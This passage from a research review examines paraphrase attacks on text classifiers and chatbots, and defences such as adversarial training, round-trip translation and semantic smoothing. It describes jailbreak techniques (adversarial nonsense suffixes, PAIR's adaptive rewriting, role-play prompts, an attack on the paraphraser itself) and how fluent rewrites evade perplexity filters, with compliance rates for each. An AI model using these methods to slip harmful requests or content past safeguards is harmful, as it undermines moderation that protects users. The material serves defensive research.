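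Such tests are rare partly because of the standard tools. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its method against TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, which change words or characters, because TextAttack, the toolkit it uses, offers few attacks newer than 2021. But the toolkit's age doesn't explain the lack of paraphrase attacks, since SCPN dates from 2018 and another public toolkit, OpenAttack, includes it.

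### Why protection tends to stay local

Each paraphraser produces a narrow range of rewordings. Einolghozati and colleagues noticed that round trips through Spanish often added "the" or an "-ing" ending, while those through Czech varied the verbs more. Training on the Spanish versions therefore gives a classifier many examples of extra articles but fewer of unusual verbs. SCPN uses only twenty templates and mostly moves phrases around, so its paraphrases give a classifier few examples of synonyms.

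Spam filters show the same pattern with smaller changes. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained filters on some attacks and tested them on others. Resistance carried over almost completely to other character edits but dropped sharply for look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The text looks the same to a reader, but the filter receives different characters and may split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

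Part of the transfer between character edits may come from the study design, because Salman and colleagues trained on altered messages from the test set. None of their attacks was a paraphrase. If protection against misspelt words doesn't extend to look-alike letters, it seems even less likely to extend to a message with different words in a different order.

Training on several attacks at once can protect a model against an unseen attack better than training on one, perhaps because the unseen attack shares features with some of those in the mixture. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* compares the two approaches, leaving one attack out of the mixture each time to serve as the unseen one. The paper's attacks change words and characters, so the mixture always included an attack similar to the unseen one.

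*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) has the fullest design of this kind. It trains models on nine kinds of character-level change, such as shuffled letters, missing vowels and keyboard typos, and tests them on a tenth at three strengths. It also trains on one kind at a time and tests on the others. Repeating these experiments with SCPN, StyleAdv, round-trip translation, a language model and a few word-level attacks would answer most of the open questions about paraphrases.

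### Wrong labels in the training data

Adversarial training gives each paraphrase the same label as the original text. If that label is wrong for the paraphrase, the developer is training the model on a wrong answer. The number of wrong labels depends on which paraphrases go into the training set.

Suppose judges find that 20% of an attack's successful rewrites no longer fit their original label. A developer attacks all 10,000 training texts, fools the model on 4,000, and adds one successful rewrite of each to the training set with its original label. That adds 800 wrong labels, about 6% of the enlarged training set.

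If the developer instead adds one paraphrase of every text, whether or not it fools the model, a smaller share of the added texts will usually have wrong labels, because paraphrases that fool the model are more likely to have changed the true label. If the model's prediction changes to match 90% of real label changes, as assumed in the earlier example of strong and weak classifiers, the 20% figure implies the following rates.

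| Model's error rate on faithful paraphrases | Share of all paraphrases with a wrong label | Wrong labels among 20,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7% | About 770 (4%) |
| 7.5% | 2.0% | About 200 (1%) |

For some paraphrasers, the share of wrong labels could be well above the table's estimates. In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020), four people compared 100 questions with their highest-scoring paraphrases and judged 84% of the pairs similar. Not all of the other 16% had the wrong answer, since two different questions about a picture can have the same answer.

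A few percent of random errors does limited damage, because most examples of each kind still have the right label. Einolghozati and colleagues found that their model lost only 0.3 points on ordinary requests after training on round-trip translations in one language, and concluded that it tolerated the noise well. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful. If a paraphraser regularly drops "only" or "fails to", the model is repeatedly trained on texts whose meaning has changed but whose labels have not, and it may learn to ignore those words. Ordinary test data might not reveal the problem if few of its labels depend on those words.

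The usual measure of robustness can reward this mistake, because a classifier that gives the original label to a paraphrase that changed the meaning counts as having resisted the attack. Consistency losses can also encourage it, since they push the model to give both versions the same score whether or not the meaning changed.

In Iyyer and colleagues' SST experiment, SCPN paraphrases broke 41.8% of reviews, and retraining on paraphrases cut that by 10.4 points. Part of that drop may not be a real improvement. Judges gave the original label to 77.1% of the successful paraphrases, so about 9.6 of the 41.8 points came from paraphrases that had lost that label, and the classifier was right to change its answer on those. In the best case, it kept doing so after retraining and made about a third fewer real mistakes. In the worst case, it learned to give nearly all of them their old labels and barely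 improved on the others. The truth is probably nearer the best case, because the test reviews were new and a model would struggle to learn such a consistent mistake.

The worst case is better on SICK. Spoiled paraphrases account for about 7.5 points and the total fell by 14, so at least about 6.5 points of the gain must be real. Having people label the paraphrases that broke the retrained classifiers would narrow the range. A second test set of rewrites meant to change the label would also narrow it, because a robust classifier should change its answer on them.

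## Does paraphrasing the input protect a model?

Instead of retraining a classifier on paraphrases, a developer can pass every input through a paraphraser first. If an attacker has used fifty queries to find a wording that fools the classifier, the paraphraser replaces that wording before the input reaches the classifier.

A developer who paraphrases every input is in effect running a paraphrase attack on their own classifier, with one candidate per text, on honest inputs as well as hostile ones. The defence therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary text as much as a plain paraphrase does. For Leite and colleagues' fact-checking classifiers, that drop was between 0.7 and 5.0 points.

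### What a rewrite should remove

How much a faithful paraphrase helps should depend on what makes the attack work.

| What the attack relies on | Example | Expected effect of a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens | A rare synonym, or a string of nonsense added to a message | Removes most of the effect, because a paraphraser has no reason to reproduce the odd tokens |
| Surface form | Spam reworded as a polite service notice | Helps only if the new wording is closer to what the classifier recognises |
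| Meaning | A harmful request wrapped in a story, which a chatbot then grants | None, because the story and the request both survive |

The surface-form case is the hardest to predict. Wieting and Gimpel's paraphraser tended to standardise its input, so it could turn a mock-Shakespearean review back into plain English. But a language model's polite version of a spam message is already in plain English, so paraphrasing it again may change little.

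A paraphrase that drops part of the text can stop an attack that relies on meaning, but the same paraphraser will also drop parts of honest messages.

### Round-trip translation against word swaps

Bhandari and Chen tested round-trip translation as a defence in *Lost In Translation* (2023). They attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with six methods that swap words or characters, then translated the successful examples into Spanish, German or French and back. On average, over 66% of the examples stopped fooling BERT after a round trip through at least one of the three languages.

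That figure overstates how well the defence works, because a developer doesn't know in advance which language to use. About half of the examples from TextFooler, the most fragile of the six attacks, survived a round trip through any single language. The 66% also covers only altered reviews. Iyyer and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often round trips break ordinary ones. At least one of ten round trips broke 20.2% of their film reviews, so a single round trip would have broken between 2% and 20% on average.

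An attacker who knows about the translation step can add it to the search. Bhandari and Chen did this by translating every candidate out and back and keeping only those that still fooled BERT. The adapted attacks succeeded on 60–75% as many reviews as the originals, a drop of about 30%, whereas the defence undid two-thirds of the examples when the attacker ignored it. Some of the resistance carried over to languages left out of the search, where 67–74% of the adapted TextFooler examples still fooled BERT.

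The adapted attacks changed more of the text. On Yelp reviews, the share of words TextFooler altered rose from 41% to 56%. Bhandari and Chen used only automatic similarity scores to check whether the attacks preserved meaning, so some of the surviving examples may no longer fit their original labels.

A language model can do the rewriting instead of a translation system. In *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), BERT classified 95.1% of AG's News items correctly before a word-level attack and 83.6% under attack when a language model rewrote the input. The next-best defence scored more than 20 points lower.

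A simple program can undo some changes to exact tokens without a paraphraser. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested detectors of machine-written text on inputs with invisible characters, extra spaces and look-alike letters. A short program deleted the invisible characters, collapsed the spaces and replaced 47 kinds of look-alike letter. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and the detectors recovered their normal accuracy on those texts. Such a program is fast and preserves the wording, but it can't undo a synonym swap because the text doesn't show which word was there before.

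### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Sultana and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence against DyDec and StaDec, their two attacks in which a language model rewrites harmful texts until a classifier accepts them. They used GPT-4o as the paraphraser, but with a prompt recommended in earlier work, it kept returning the same sentence about its training data ending in October 2023. A new one-line prompt fixed this. In a live filter, the classifier would have received that sentence in place of every message, and the developer might not have noticed without reading the paraphraser's output.

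They used the working prompt to paraphrase each successful adversarial example once, then counted how often the classifier returned to the right label. The last column gives results for an attack that inserts instructions to the model into the text. All figures are percentages.

| Task | GPT-4o: DyDec | GPT-4o: StaDec | Llama: DyDec | Llama: StaDec | Llama: inserted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
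| Text-message spam | 21.6 | 40.0 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 54.1 |
| Second spam set | 25.2 | 27.0 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 88.5 |
| Hateful tweets | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Toxic comments | 1.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 36.4 |
| False political statements | 10.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

The same paraphraser worked much better against inserted instructions than against rewritten text, as expected if the instructions depend on their exact form. Against DyDec and StaDec, it did best on spam, but even there it usually restored fewer than three in ten examples. The 40% figure comes from 10 of 25 examples, so its margin of error is about 19 points.

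The near-zero rates on hateful tweets may partly reflect rewrites that were no longer hateful, but Sultana and colleagues give another reason that is more worrying for moderators. Language models trained to be polite tend to soften abuse when they paraphrase it. A filter that paraphrases every post could therefore soften undisguised hateful posts enough that the classifier lets them through.

Such a loss can be large. One plain paraphrase got more than a third of the invented stories past Pfründer and colleagues' lie detector. An insurer that paraphrased every claim as a defence would risk letting through false claims from people who had not tried to evade its detector.

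Paraphrasing the input is riskiest when the label depends on the wording, as in detecting machine-written text. Shill and Nandi found that doing so before classification lowered a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked ones. A paraphraser leaves its own traces on both human and machine writing, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Paraphrasing helped somewhat against Kaneko's attack on automated reviewers. Rewriting the abstracts again before review removed part of the gain in score. The attack relied on the abstracts' wording, which a second paraphrase could change while preserving the papers' claims.

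### Nonsense strings and chatbots

Most research on this defence concerns jailbreaks rather than classifiers. One kind of jailbreak adds a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. A program changes the string token by token until the chatbot complies, so the attack relies on those exact tokens.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase such prompts before passing them to three small open chatbots. The table gives the share of harmful requests each chatbot complied with.

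| Chatbot | With the string | With the string, then paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Because paraphrasing removed the adversarial string but kept the request, Vicuna and Guanaco returned to almost exactly the rate at which they granted the plain request. Removing the string could not help Alpaca, which granted nearly every harmful request even without it. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

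On ordinary instructions, paraphrasing lowered the quality of the chatbots' answers by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, so the chatbot received the answer as its prompt. Vicuna responded by thanking the user for the information.

Jain and colleagues also attacked the paraphraser itself. With access to its parameters, they found an input that made it output a ten-token string of their choosing, so an attacker could get the nonsense through to the chatbot. The attack is much harder if the attacker can't see the paraphraser's parameters or prompt.

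### Several rewrites, one vote

A single paraphrase can fail by chance. Smoothing reduces this risk by making several altered copies of an input, running the model on each, and taking a majority vote. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses rewrites that aim to preserve meaning. A language model corrects the spelling, changes the verbs to the past tense, swaps in synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it or reformats it. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge model marks each answer as a refusal or compliance. The user receives one of the answers from the majority.

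If each rewrite independently leads to a harmful answer with the probability in the first column, a vote of seven has the following effect.

| One rewrite | Majority of seven |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 87.4% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

Voting helps when most rewrites break the attack, but makes things worse when most preserve it. It also limits an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same prompt to a defence that rewrites at random. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of preserving the attack, an attacker who submits the prompt ten times succeeds at least once 65% of the time without a vote and less than 3% of the time with one.

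Ji and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on Vicuna, using jailbreaks generated against the undefended model. Their fluent prompts came from PAIR, the adaptive rewriting attack that Deniz and colleagues also used. The last two columns show how Vicuna performed in ordinary use. They give the share of formatting instructions it followed and the share of its answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to those of an older model. All figures are percentages.

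| Defence | Nonsense strings succeed | Fluent prompts succeed | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| Jain and colleagues' single paraphrase | 20 | 36 | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| Vote over spelling corrections | 14 | 52 | 42.9 | 81.9 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12 | 40 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Vote over summaries | 4 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Vote over rewrites chosen for each prompt | 2 | 20 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

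The fluent prompts still worked more often than the nonsense strings under every defence. Summaries gave the best protection of any single kind of rewrite but also did the most damage to ordinary instructions, probably because a summary can drop details such as the fictional frame that makes an attack work or a user's request for an answer without capital letters.

The method in the last row appears to avoid this trade-off. It uses a small network to choose the kind of rewrite for each prompt, and the network learned to favour summaries for jailbreaks and spelling corrections for ordinary instructions. In effect, it detects attacks and uses the harsher rewrites mainly on them. Ji and colleagues trained the network on different prompts from those used for the table, but they came from the same two kinds of jailbreak and one of the same instruction datasets, so the method may do worse on unfamiliar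 attacks.

The defence also did worse when PAIR ran directly against the defended chatbot. PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% for the undefended chatbot in the same test. The defence therefore cut PAIR's successes by a little over half, whereas it had cut those of the ready-made prompts by four-fifths.

### When the meaning is the attack

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested semantic smoothing on harmful requests in fluent English. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources. Most relied on role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios, and none depended on a particular string of tokens. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and the defence took a vote over seven rewrites. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset.

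Pratap and colleagues recorded their predictions before looking at the results. They expected a rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning to keep the attack too, so the attack success rate should stay at or above the undefended rate. They also expected the seven votes on each prompt to be nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe.

| Model | No defence | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56.0% | 62.5% |
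| Phi-4 | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of the six | 13.3% | 16.0% |

Both predictions held. With smoothing, 192 of 1,200 conversations (16%) ended in a harmful answer, 2.67 points above the undefended average. That rise could easily be chance, since the undefended average comes from 600 conversations and the difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The audit is therefore good evidence that smoothing gave little or no protection here, but weak evidence that it made the models less safe.

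Nearly all of that evidence comes from Granite and Phi-4. The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence could not raise their refusal rates. The audit also did not measure how often smoothing made the models refuse harmless requests.

These results may differ from those of Ji and colleagues on fluent prompts partly because the two groups got their prompts differently. PAIR searches for a wording that works on one chatbot, and almost any change may weaken a wording found that way. The public prompts had not been tuned to the six models. Any success they had came from the scenario itself, which all seven rewrites could preserve.

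### What seven safe votes prove

Ji and colleagues claim no mathematical guarantee for their method. Pratap and colleagues asked whether seven votes could support one. Suppose all seven rewrites of a prompt lead to safe answers, and let $p$ be the unknown share of safe answers among all the rewrites that the paraphraser might produce. Seven safe answers in a row have probability $p^7$. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a lower limit on such a share, finds the value of $p$ at which this result would be a 2.5% fluke:

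$$p^7 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/7} \approx 0.59$$

With 97.5% confidence, then, at least 59% of the possible rewrites lead to a safe answer. That is more than half, so a majority vote over unlimited rewrites would also be safe. Showing this with a unanimous vote takes at least six rewrites, because five give a lower limit of only $0.025^{1/5}$, or about 48%. A single unsafe vote among seven lowers the limit to about 42%. Showing that at least 90% of rewrites are safe would take about 35 safe votes in a row.

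This certificate covers only the rewrites of one input that one paraphraser would make with its current prompt and settings. It no longer applies if a word of the prompt changes, so it does not limit what an attacker could achieve by rewording the prompt. It also certifies that the labels agree, not that they are correct. If seven paraphrases of a disguised spam message all pass as harmless, the same calculation certifies the message as harmless.

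A robustness certificate in the usual sense also requires finding the worst result over every input altered by up to a set amount. Random masking makes that possible. Suppose a defence hides 16 of a text's 20 words at random, classifies the 4 that remain, and repeats this many times. If an attacker swaps one word, that word is hidden four times out of five, and in those cases the swap doesn't change what the classifier sees. The share of votes for any label can therefore move by at most 20 points, whatever the new word is. A lower limit of 0.59 on that share could fall to 0.39, so seven votes aren't enough to rule out a successful one-word swap. Eleven votes in agreement would be enough, because they raise the lower limit to about 0.72.

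*CluCERT* (2025) uses an argument of this kind to certify text classifiers against a limited number of word substitutions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certificates that cover every text within a set distance when the defence randomly masks or replaces words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the same two steps, first computing a Clopper–Pearson limit from the votes and then finding the worst case within a limit on edits. The calculation requires knowing the exact noise distribution, in which each token is altered independently at a fixed rate.

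Neither condition holds when whole sentences change. A paraphrase attack can alter nearly every word, so almost every random selection would include some of the changes, and the votes could move by up to 100 points. If the defence itself paraphrases, the second step can't be carried out, because no formula describes how a language model's rewrites change when its input does.

### When the cost is worth paying

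Smoothing with seven copies takes seven rewrites and seven answers for each chatbot request. If a model also judges the answers, that adds seven verdicts, for a total of 21 model calls instead of one. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls. For a classifier the size of BERT, even one rewrite by a large language model takes far more compute than the classification.

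Whether the defence improves accuracy overall depends on how common attacks are. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that are successful attacks, $r$ the share of those that the defence corrects, and $c$ the accuracy it costs on everything else. It prevents more errors than it causes only if

$$a > \frac{c}{r + c}$$

The assumed loss in the table is 3.5 points, which Leite and colleagues measured on short claims when the classifier was given the evidence. The shares corrected are rounded from the experiments above.

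| Attack | Share corrected | Attacks must exceed this share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's word swaps, one round trip | 50% | 7% |
| DyDec's spam, GPT-4o | 25% | 12% |
| DyDec's hateful tweets, GPT-4o | 2% | 64% |

These thresholds weight all errors equally. A bank might accept many misfiled messages to stop one fraud, while a moderator is accountable for each honest post they remove by mistake.

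A developer can reduce the loss of quality by rewriting only suspicious inputs, as Jain and colleagues suggest. Their filter, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, caught all of the nonsense strings and flagged roughly one ordinary prompt in ten, so the loss would fall to about a tenth. But fluent rewrites look as probable as ordinary text. Sultana and colleagues tested filters of this kind, set to flag about 1% of unaltered texts. The filters missed between 77% and 100% of DyDec's and StaDec's examples, which would have gone to the classifier without being rewritten.
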